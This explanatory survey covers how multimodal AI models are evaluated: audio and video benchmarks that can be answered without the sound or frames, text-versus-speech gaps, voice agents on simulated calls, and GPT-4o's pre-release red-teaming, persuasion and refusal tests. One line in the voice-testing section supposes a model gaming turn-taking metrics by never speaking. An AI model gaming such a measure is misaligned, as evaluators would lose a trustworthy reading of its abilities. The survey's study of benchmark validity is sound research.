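All four models do much better when they can answer from the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus have nearly the same total score, but the Qwen model is clearly better for finding a siren in a long recording. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 79% on another listening benchmark, *RAIL* (2026), so readers can't tell much from a single "audio" score about which sounds a model can handle.

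### Can a model answer without the sound?

Audio benchmarks have the same weakness as the image benchmarks that models could answer without the picture. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound". Foo and colleagues ran eight open models on three benchmarks with and without the audio. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | With sound | Without sound | Guessing | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
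|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 61 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72 | 42 |

The share kept is a model's score without audio divided by its score with audio. The last column subtracts the chance score from both before dividing. By that measure, the models kept 29% to 45% of their score without audio, which is still a lot for a listening test.

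Models need the audio much more for some topics than for others. On MMAU-Pro's questions about environmental sounds, the models scored 44.5% with the sound and 41.6% without it, so the recordings hardly helped. On questions about speech, scores were 25 to 28 points lower without the audio.

A text-only model can do surprisingly well too. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored 48.3% on MMAU without receiving any audio. That is less than five points below the 53.0% Gemini 1.5 Pro scored on the full test in 2024.

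Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces. Among the questions that needed the sound, they found that only 3.0 to 4.2% needed the whole clip. That figure is probably an underestimate, because they counted a question as answerable from a single piece if the model got it right with any of the pieces. A model guessing independently among four options for each of five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

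Evaluators need to remove the audio completely to get a no-audio baseline. Sakshi and colleagues replaced the audio with random noise, and two models' scores hardly changed, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell sharply. But *When Silence Matters* (2025) found that noise and even silence can change a model's answers to text-only questions. A model may therefore score lower with noise because the noise distracted it, not because it had used the original audio.

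Not every benchmark has this problem. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio such as coughs and heart sounds, reports that all three models it tested without sound scored substantially lower than they did with it. Benchmarks made by converting written questions to speech also largely avoid the problem, because the question itself is in the recording. Their weakness is that a perfect transcript would be enough to answer them.

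### The same questions in text and in speech

That weakness can be useful, because if a transcript contains everything a model needs, any difference between its text and speech scores must come from the change of modality. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test voice assistants on general knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Most of the spoken questions were synthetic, but some were real recordings.

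VITA, an open model, scored 75.4 out of 100 with written questions and 34.7 with the same questions in speech. GPT-4o's audio version took only spoken questions and scored 86.4, while the text version scored 89.5, so GPT-4o seemed to have almost no gap between speech and text.

Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) found a much larger one. The benchmark has 1,000 logic puzzles spoken by 23 synthetic voices. In one puzzle, the model hears a list of three blackberries, two strawberries, an apple and several other fruits, and must give the total. GPT-4o scored 92% when both the question and the answer were text, 74% when it answered a written question in speech, and 66% when both were speech.

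Random guessing would get about 37.5% of the puzzles right, because three quarters of them have only two possible answers and the rest ask for a number, which is rarely guessed correctly. After subtracting chance from both scores, GPT-4o's 66% on speech is about half its 92% on text: (66 − 37.5)/(92 − 37.5) = 0.52.

Speaking the answer apparently lowered the score more than listening to the question did. Chen and colleagues had scored written replies to spoken questions, which may explain why their gap was so small. Working step by step also helps with logic puzzles, and a model may skip steps when it has to say them aloud. However, the text score came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the speech score from the separate Realtime model, so the switch from text to speech may not explain the whole difference.

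The gap on these puzzles has since closed, and the benchmark is saturated. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists StepAudio 3 Realtime at 99.7%, followed by Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus at 99.2% and Phonic 1 at 98.9%. It has no text scores for these models, but they could be at most about a point higher. StepAudio takes 8.8 seconds on average to start speaking, which would be frustrating on a phone call. Phonic 1 takes only 0.6 seconds, so a high score no longer requires a long delay.

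The gap seemed far larger on harder questions. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) converted problems from an American mathematics competition to speech. GPT-5 solved 74.8% of them in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. But GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved only 10.4% in text, so most of the 69-point gap seems to come from comparing a reasoning model with one that has to answer quickly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of modality.

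The best comparison so far tests the same model on the same conversations in text and in speech. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) introduces Omnilingua-AudioMC, a set of 354 conversations in ten languages. The tested model writes the last reply in each conversation, and a judge model checks whether the reply meets every criterion on a list. The model may need to use a fact or follow an instruction from several turns earlier, or keep track of changes, such as when a speaker changes a recipe from five sticks of butter to ten and back.

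The text version keeps these hesitations and corrections, so it isn't a tidied-up, easier test. The English speech consists of human recordings and the other nine languages use synthetic voices. The scores are the percentage of conversations in which the model met every criterion:

| Model | Text | Speech | Change | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
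| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | −6.9 | −7.3 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | −6.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | −31.6 | −24.9 |

Meta's Muse-Spark has the highest score in text and the lowest in speech, so a buyer who chose a voice model by its text score would pick the worst of the six. Qwen3.8 Omni scores almost the same in both. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but they have published their code, and Alibaba's older Qwen3.5 Omni came second to last in speech.

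To find the cause of the gaps, the researchers had each model transcribe the user's turns, then replaced some of the audio with the model's own transcripts. For Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing the earlier turns helped more than replacing the latest one. These models could evidently extract useful words from the audio, but used them less well when they weren't written out as text. The earlier turns outnumber the latest one, so the amount of audio replaced may matter as much as its position. In their test of image encoders, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues similarly found that the information reached the language model, which failed to use it.

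The gap between text and speech scores has closed on short puzzles and, for at least one model, in longer conversations. For other current models, it ranges from a few points to half the score.

### Native audio against a cascade

In 2024, cascades usually answered spoken questions better than native audio models did. VoiceBench compared LLaMA-Omni, an open native audio model that uses Whisper's speech encoder and Llama 3.1 8B, with a cascade of Whisper and the same language model. The comparison is unusually clean because the systems share these parts, and the cascade scored 79.1 to LLaMA-Omni's 37.5. A cascade with GPT-4o as its language model scored 87.2, slightly above the 86.4 of GPT-4o's own audio version. Artificial Analysis also found that a cascade with GPT-4o did almost as well on Big Bench Audio as GPT-4o did with text.

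A cascade even won on MMAU, where many questions are about sounds and music. Sakshi and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio describe each clip and gave the description to GPT-4o, which scored 58.7% on the full test. Qwen2-Audio scored 52.5% when it answered directly. Evidently, adding a strong reasoning model can improve on the score of a weak audio model.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked whether native audio models do anything that a cascade doesn't. He compared Ultravox, another open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a cascade that used the same language model. One task was to sort spoken news items into four topics. He measured the agreement between the two systems with Cohen's kappa,

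κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. Their κ was 0.93. If the four topics are equally common, c is about 0.25 and the systems gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases. Ultravox therefore behaves almost exactly like a cascade on this task.

Native audio should have an advantage when tone matters. Billa tested this with clips from television shows:

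| System | Emotion, 7 options | Sarcasm, 2 options |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B) | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |

Only Gemini clearly beat the cascade, and only on sarcasm. Gemini uses a different language model from the cascade, so its lead may come partly from a better understanding of the words. The cascade's 52% on emotion means the script often reveals the emotion, which makes these clips a poor test of whether a model can hear tone. A better test would use the same sentence spoken in several tones of voice.

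The cascade handled noise better than Gemini did. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini's score at judging whether a spoken review was positive fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. The cascade lost only 2.6 points and overtook Gemini, probably because Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

With better training, models that process audio directly can outperform cascades. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) trained two open models to reason as well from speech as from text. On spoken multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.8%, compared with 75.6% for a cascade, and Phi-4-Multimodal scored 79.8%, compared with 73.4% for a cascade. Both models still scored higher when given text, by two and four points respectively.

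### Testing a live conversation

All the tests so far play a finished recording and wait for the reply. A phone caller may pause mid-sentence, interrupt the answer, say "mm-hmm" or speak to someone else in the room.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates such calls to customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. A text model writes the caller's lines and a synthetic voice speaks them. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds and passes sound in both directions at each step, so the caller and the tested model can talk at the same time. The tested model can look up and change records in a database. After the call, a program checks whether the database is in the right state, for example whether the model exchanged the right jigsaw puzzle.

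Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% of the 278 tasks with clear speech, and between 26% and 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% in text. But GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice model with clear speech. As with the mathematics problems, much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice models comes from reasoning rather than speech.

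Ray and colleagues also measured how the models behaved during the difficult calls:

| Vendor | Reaction time | Reacts when it should | Cuts the caller off | Ignores sounds not meant for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's perfect score for reacting is less impressive given its 6% in the last column. Its model reacted to nearly everything, including coughs and remarks to other people. Each of these measures alone would be easy to game. For example, a model could avoid interrupting by never speaking.

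Accents mattered much more here than in OpenAI's 2024 test. On the shop tasks, they lowered the score of OpenAI's voice model from 71% to 60% and xAI's from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by only a point. The models and voices differ from those in the 2024 test, but the tasks are probably the main reason for the difference in results. A caller has to give a name or email address first, and the models often got these wrong even when the caller spelled them out. The accents were again synthetic, so real callers could get different results.

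Artificial Analysis now has a separate test for this weakness. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the model phones a simulated customer to collect a single detail, such as a medication or an address. The model gets credit only if it records the detail correctly in all three calls: one normal, one with heavy line noise and one with heavily altered speech.

Scores on the customer service tasks have risen quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best result of 52.1%. Its leaderboard now lists Phonic 1 at 79.9% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5%. Artificial Analysis has also introduced a second version of the test, whose scores aren't comparable with those from the first. But several June scores still appear unchanged on the leaderboard, so the new version probably doesn't explain the rise.

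GPT-Live-1's score depends heavily on the reasoning model behind it. It scored 59.3% with Sol at low effort and 74.5% with Astra at medium effort, in one run each.

OpenAI reported an average response delay of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, while Artificial Analysis lists 1.49 seconds for the December 2024 Realtime version. The two figures may not be comparable, since Artificial Analysis's may include delay from the internet connection and harder questions.

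Researchers are still adding parts of real conversations that earlier tests left out. *DuplexWorld* (2026) adds spoken navigation to office tasks, on the grounds that voice models have outgrown the older benchmarks. *μ-Bench* (2026) puts several people in the same conversation, each with their own goals and permissions, whereas earlier tests treated a second voice as noise.

Simulated callers can't judge whether a conversation was pleasant, so Artificial Analysis also has people carry out the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed systems and choose the one they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, as Chatbot Arena does. Some of the systems are cascades, which chain together separate models for speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis.

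People's preferences differ from the automatic scores. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus is second on both the logic puzzles and the turn-taking test, but its rating of 798 is the lowest on the leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting has the highest rating, 1089, although it solves only 71.3% of the puzzles. By the Elo formula, people would prefer Qwen to Gemini in about 16% of direct comparisons. They also prefer Gemini to Grok Voice 3.0, although Grok completed 94.8% of the tasks people gave it and Gemini completed 74.6%. But in more than half of the scenarios, callers only ask for information, so they can like a voice model without needing it to complete a booking.

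## What does a test with video measure?

In mid-2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 75.0% of the questions on Video-MME, a benchmark of 900 YouTube videos, and GPT-4o answered 71.9%. Both models received still frames without audio. For the longest videos, Gemini received about three times as many frames as GPT-4o, so the extra frames may explain part of its lead. Many of the questions could be answered without a video.

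### What happens between two frames

A model receives a video as still frames, sometimes with timestamps, subtitles or the soundtrack, so it can miss what happens between frames. If the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that at least one shows an event lasting d seconds is d/g, or 1 if d is larger than g. Fifty frames from a one-hour film are 3,600/50 = 72 seconds apart, so a five-second event has only a 7% chance of being shown. If no frame shows it, the model can only guess, and a wrong answer is not evidence that it understands video badly.

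Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Video-MME*, used each model's own settings and tried to give it more frames where they could. The frame counts below are theirs, applied to a one-hour video:

| Model | Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance that a five-second event is in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 | 8 | 450 | 1% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 10 | 360 | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 32 | 113 | 4% |
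| GPT-4o | 384 | 9.4 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,800 | 2 | 100% |

*LongVideoBench* (2024) shows how much the number of frames matters, because it tested the same models with different frame limits. GPT-4o scored 41.7% with one frame, 58.0% with up to 16 and 66.7% with up to 256. The last doubling, from 128 to 256, added 3.2 points, about as much as Gemini's lead on Video-MME. Gemini scored 64.0% with the same 256-frame limit, 2.7 points below GPT-4o.

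Giving every model the same number of frames isn't always fair. Idefics2, an open model, scored 49.7% with 16 frames and 30.9% with 64, because it could not handle the longer input.

### The main tests of 2024

*EgoSchema* (2023) uses three-minute first-person video clips. It introduced the certificate, the shortest set of parts of a clip that a person must watch to be sure of the answer. The median certificate in EgoSchema lasts about 100 seconds. The first models tested scored below 33%, and people scored 76%.

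A model may not need many frames to pick the right option, even when a question has a long certificate. *LongVideoBench* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 2.5 points on EgoSchema with 150 frames instead of 16.

For *MVBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted questions about still images to involve time. For example, "Is the man on the stage?" became "What direction is the man moving?" They defined 20 such tasks and built 4,000 questions from 11 existing datasets, mostly with clips of 5 to 35 seconds. They intended the tasks to need more than one frame, but one of their examples asks whether a lamp is on at any point, and if it is, a single frame can be enough to answer.

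Video-MME has 2,700 questions, each with four options, about videos that last from 11 seconds to an hour. For the long videos, the median certificate is almost 15 minutes. These are the scores in per cent, without sound or subtitles:

| Model | Under 2 minutes | 4 to 15 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.7 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 70.3 | 65.3 | 71.9 |

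Gemini did worse on long videos, which have more questions that need reasoning and require the model to find the relevant frames among more than a thousand. Sparse frames can hardly explain the drop, because Gemini still received one frame every two seconds.

LongVideoBench has 6,678 questions about videos of up to an hour. Each question describes a moment, such as a police dog appearing beside a car with an open boot, and then asks what happened. The model has to find the moment before it can answer. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 44.3%, on questions that required putting several scenes in order.

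According to *LongVideoBench*, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o only on videos of about three minutes, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own benchmark.

### Shuffling the frames, or removing them

In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave models the questions without the videos. GPT-4o scored as much as 50% on Video-MME, where guessing scores 25%.

Fu and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They had given the questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro without the videos and sent those it could answer back for revision, after which it scored below 15%. Like B-Clean, this kind of filter also removes lucky guesses, which probably explains a score so far below chance. Other models, or even Gemini with another prompt, might still not need the video. (With models from late 2025, Asadi and colleagues found the same weakness in Video-MME and Video-MMMU.)

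Feng and colleagues then used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in several benchmarks into four groups. A question needs no video if both models answer it correctly without the video. It needs the frames but not their order if both models answer correctly with the frames in order and after two random shuffles. It needs the order if at least one model answers correctly with the frames in order and incorrectly after shuffling.

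| Benchmark | Needs no video | Needs frames, not their order | Needs the order | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| EgoSchema (500 questions) | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| LongVideoBench (1,337 questions) | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| LVBench (very long videos) | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

The estimated share of questions that need the order could be too high, because a question can land in this group when a model guesses right once and wrong the next time. It could also be too low, because the last group may contain questions about order that were too hard for both models.

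The groups can also be too small to compare models. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL 7B beat LLaVA-Video 7B by four points overall, but on the 45 questions that depend on frame order it got 17 right (37.8%) and LLaVA-Video got 21 (46.7%). Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen2-VL understands time less well, but the difference is only four answers.

The largest study of this kind is *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. Song and colleagues took 300 questions from each and measured how well Gemini 3.5 Flash answered them with 32 frames. They then looked for the least information with which some model came within five points of that score:

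| Least information needed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions in the same benchmark, with answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these was enough | 38 |

On the 51 benchmarks tested with shuffling, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video score. An earlier study, *What Happens When* (2025), found that two LLaVA-OneVision models kept more than 82% on nine benchmarks.

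A benchmark with carefully written questions can still fail this audit if it is very hard. Suppose guessing scores 25% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 29% with the video. Blind guessing is then within five points of the full-video score, so the benchmark fails even if its text contains no clues to the answers. Song and colleagues note that many of the failures in which the model saw only the answer options come from benchmarks where the full-video score was close to chance.

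Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% failed before the models received any picture, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. Song and colleagues suspect that the increase is partly because benchmark developers now use language models to write or polish questions, which can leave clues in the text.

### Which questions need motion and order?

Benchmarks about time did best in the audit. Of the 18, 10 passed every check, though six failed on the answer options alone. Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge often failed because the question or the captions already contained the facts. This is a particular problem for questions about causes. For example, a person asked why a glass broke can guess that it fell without watching the video. MVBench has a better kind of question, about which objects in an artificial scene would collide if someone removed a cylinder, because general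 knowledge is of little help in answering it.

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, separated the need for several frames from the need for their order. He tested small open models from two families, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on TempCompass, a benchmark of 410 short videos. The table gives the points that the models gained from the full video compared with a single frame, and compared with the same frames shuffled:

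| Question about | Gain over one frame (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) | Gain over shuffled frames (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| Change, such as a colour turning from pink to blue | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order of events | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

Questions about change and order are the best tests of how well a model understands time. Questions about speed need several frames, but the order of those frames hardly matters. Most questions about actions don't need motion. With blank frames, the models answered about half of the action questions correctly, compared with 29% for guessing.

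Even a model that uses the order of the frames may not get that order from the pictures. Each frame's vectors also carry numbers that mark its position in the sequence. Rahman played clips backwards but left these numbers as they were in the original. When asked which way an object moved, Qwen3-VL described the reversed movement in 61 to 65% of cases, while Molmo2 described the original movement in 62 to 67%. When the numbers matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 also described the reversed movement. The two families have similar scores on TempCompass, so the score does not show this difference. However, the numbers and frames agree in ordinary videos, and larger models may behave differently.

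A model's answers can also reflect how events usually unfold rather than what the video shows. TempCompass contains 95 clips that run backwards. Molmo2's 8-billion-parameter version scored 57% on them and 79% on the originals. Of its mistakes on the reversed clips, 73% were the answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% if its mistakes were random. For example, models given a construction film played backwards answered that the building was going up.

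### Pairs of nearly identical videos

The newest benchmarks use pairs of videos that look alike but call for different answers to the same question, such as a door opening and the same door closing. A model that ignores the order of the frames gives the same answer both times, so it gets one right and one wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but it scores zero if the benchmark gives credit only when both answers are correct.

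*TimeBlind* (2026) uses such pairs. On its strictest measure, GPT-5 scored 4.5% with one random frame, 3.0% with shuffled frames and 1.5% without any video.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results on DyBench. A model trained with the paper's method scored 58.1% with the full video, 13.2% with shuffled frames, 7.4% with one frame and 1.1% with text only. Random guessing would score 13.3%. The text-only score is far below chance because the model gets the same input for both videos in a pair and nearly always repeats its answer.

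*What's the Catch?* (2026) introduces TimeCatch, which changes the timing of a sequence but not its visual content. Both approaches should hold up better than filtering out the questions that current models can answer without the video, because a stronger language model's extra knowledge of things like doors would not help it answer.

### How good are models now?

Song and colleagues also filtered about half a million questions from these benchmarks and kept 840 of the hardest. The best models of 2026 did well on them when they could use tools to pick and enlarge frames:

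| | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 23.9% |
| Molmo2 8B, without tools | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Tools largely solve the problem of sampled frames missing an event. A model can skim a video, find the right minute and then extract every frame from it. On the same questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 19.8 points higher with tools than with a fixed set of at most 512 frames. Even with tools, it did worse on videos longer than ten minutes than on shorter ones, as did GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

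These results don't yet show that the models understand video better than people. The human scores for the four groups of questions are 56, 68, 56 and 40%, all multiples of four, so the volunteers may have answered only about 25 questions per group. If so, chance alone could move their average by ten points. Claude Opus 5 also checked the answers before the final selection, and this check may have removed correct questions that it could not solve. The open models scored low partly because the filter used one of them, Qwen3-VL 8B, to remove questions that were too easy.

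### Picture and sound together

Many videos need their soundtrack. Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the Video-MME frames alone, then with sound, then with subtitles instead:

| Input | All videos | Long videos | Artistic performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 75.0% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Frames and sound | 79.4% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Frames and subtitles | 81.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% |

Sound raised the score on Video-MME by about four points, or some 120 of the 2,700 questions, so the benchmark mainly tests understanding of pictures even when the sound is on. Subtitles helped more than sound did, so most of the benefit of sound probably came from the spoken words. Sound made no difference for artistic performances, where one might expect it to matter most.

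On LongVideoBench, removing the video frames lowered GPT-4o's score much more than removing the subtitles. The model scored 66.7% with both, 60.6% with frames only and 44.6% with subtitles only. Adding subtitles to the frames raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by just one point.

Unlike these two benchmarks, OmniBench, also from 2024, was designed so that every question needs both channels. It combines a picture with a sound clip. A suitable question might show four musicians, play a recording of one instrument and ask who is playing. The sound identifies the instrument, and the picture shows who is holding it. To check such a test, an evaluator has to run it with both channels, with each one alone and with neither. If the questions need both, only the first score should be far above chance. Song and colleagues' audit does not cover this kind of test because it left out benchmarks that require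 audio.

### Live video

Since December 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini have let people talk about what their phone's camera shows, but this use remains poorly tested. In nearly all the tests above, the model receives a finished recording and a question with a fixed set of answers. GPT-6 Astra can go through every frame of a short clip before it answers. In a live conversation, the model must reply within moments, using only the video so far.

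Suppose a cook points a phone at a pan and asks the model to say when the butter starts to brown. The model has to keep watching, stay quiet until the butter browns, and then speak without being asked again. A correct answer 30 seconds late is useless, so a test would have to score delay and false alarms as well as what the model says.

Some benchmarks cover part of this. Song and colleagues cite StreamingBench, from 2024, as a test of streaming video. Such tests ask the model questions at certain points in a recording and let it use only what came before. The model can't look ahead, but the recording doesn't react to what the model says. A real user would move the camera if the model asked to see the other side of a label, or would interrupt a wrong answer. Evaluators could extend the simulated phone calls they use for voice models by adding a camera feed that changes in response to the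 model's requests.

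## Did safety testing before release cover the new inputs and outputs?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech for several kinds of misuse before most people could talk to the model, but it tested for the most dangerous abilities almost entirely in text. Similarly, Anthropic and Google tested how their models responded to harmful requests that came with pictures, but described their tests for hacking and biological weapons without mentioning pictures. GPT-4o is the most useful case to follow in detail because OpenAI released its modalities one after another and published separate results for speech.

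### Tests and releases in order

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start work on GPT-4o |
| 8 May | OpenAI updates its risk ratings |
| 13 May | Users get text and image input with text output |
| Late June | The four phases of outside testing end |
| July | A small group of subscribers gets the voice mode |
| 7 August | METR, an independent testing organisation, reports its results |
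| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| 24 September | The wider release of the voice mode begins |
| 12 December | Subscribers begin to get live video |

The outside testers were red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. OpenAI worked with more than 100 of them from 29 countries. The first ten used only text and audio, in single exchanges. The next group of 30 could also send images, and a third group of 65 could also receive them. In the last phase, 65 people talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app and could show it video.

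OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text and images on 13 May, before red-teaming was over. The dedicated programme was about ten weeks into its roughly 16, and OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had taken part by then. Most voice users got the model about three months after the red-teaming ended.

Live video reached users in December, more than five months after the red-teamers tested GPT-4o in June. OpenAI had released a newer version of the model in the meantime, so what the red-teamers saw may not match what users got.

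### One week for the catastrophic risks

OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks under its own Preparedness Framework, which in 2024 covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rates each category low, medium, high or critical, and may release a model only if every rating is medium or lower once safeguards are in place.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into a single week, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. They said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

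OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach. His team had done dry runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

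These accounts are mostly consistent. OpenAI's system card describes tests throughout the model's development and "a final sweep before model launch", and the disputed week was probably that final sweep. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and its scores were so low in some areas that a few more weeks would hardly have changed the ratings. For example, it solved none of the college-level hacking challenges, even with ten attempts at each.

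A short schedule is more dangerous when a model is close to a threshold, because testers can only measure the ability they manage to draw out, and finding better prompts and tools takes time. The time pressure mainly affected the text tests, since Held said OpenAI had delayed some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

### Which risks did OpenAI test in speech?

Of the four risk categories, OpenAI tested only persuasion in speech:

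| Category | Test | Modality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions | text | low |
| Biological threats | experts and novices answer questions with the internet or with the model | text | low |
| Persuasion | articles and chatbots; spoken clips and conversations | text and speech | medium in text, low in speech |
| Autonomy | tasks such as setting up an open model on a rented server | text | low |

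Four risks and four kinds of input (text, images, audio and video) make 16 combinations, and these tests cover five of them. Not all 16 need testing, since reading code aloud to a model would probably not help a hacker. But a model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category, so an untested combination can never raise it.

The GPT-4o system card is not quite consistent about whether these evaluations covered images. The main text introduces them as tests of the model's text capabilities, but a footnote says most of them focused on text and vision, depending on the risk. The descriptions of the hacking, biology and autonomy tests don't mention images, and the web version of the card says the autonomy tests took place in a text-only environment.

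The web version also states that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". OpenAI ran an experiment that supports this for persuasion. For the other three categories, OpenAI judged that speech adds nothing important to text, which is plausible but not something it measured.

### The persuasion study

To test how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states where one party was expected to win the Senate race easily. Some listened to a recorded clip of either GPT-4o or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had shifted, and asked again a week later.

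GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. The web version of the card has the figures behind these ratios:

| Speaker and format | Shift straight afterwards | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| GPT-4o clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |

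GPT-4o's clips and conversations were about equally persuasive. Its conversations look weaker next to the humans' mainly because the humans were more persuasive when they could respond to the listener. Almost all of the effect had disappeared after a week for both, so a single conversation with either seems to change few minds for long.

The study is a good test of one conversation, but the risk also depends on how many conversations someone can afford. At the prices OpenAI charged developers in October 2024, a ten-minute conversation in which the model spoke half the time cost about $1.50. A campaign could run thousands of these at once, which it could not do with human volunteers. A model with 65% of a person's effect per conversation could therefore have a larger total effect.

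The results also don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in writing. For text, OpenAI measured opinions on political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage, and compared GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human texts in three of 12 comparisons, which was enough for a rating of medium. The voice study measured party preference and used a different human baseline. To compare speech with writing, OpenAI would have had to present the same arguments in both.

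### Did refusals carry over to speech?

A model that refuses a harmful request in writing may not refuse it in speech. To check, OpenAI had a synthetic voice read its written safety tests aloud, and scored transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken answers. It published the card as a PDF and as a web page, both dated 8 August, and the scores differ:

| Version | Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Answers that are not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
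| PDF | No needless refusal | 81% | 82% |
| Web page | Answers that are not unsafe | 99% | 100% |
| Web page | No needless refusal | 89% | 91% |

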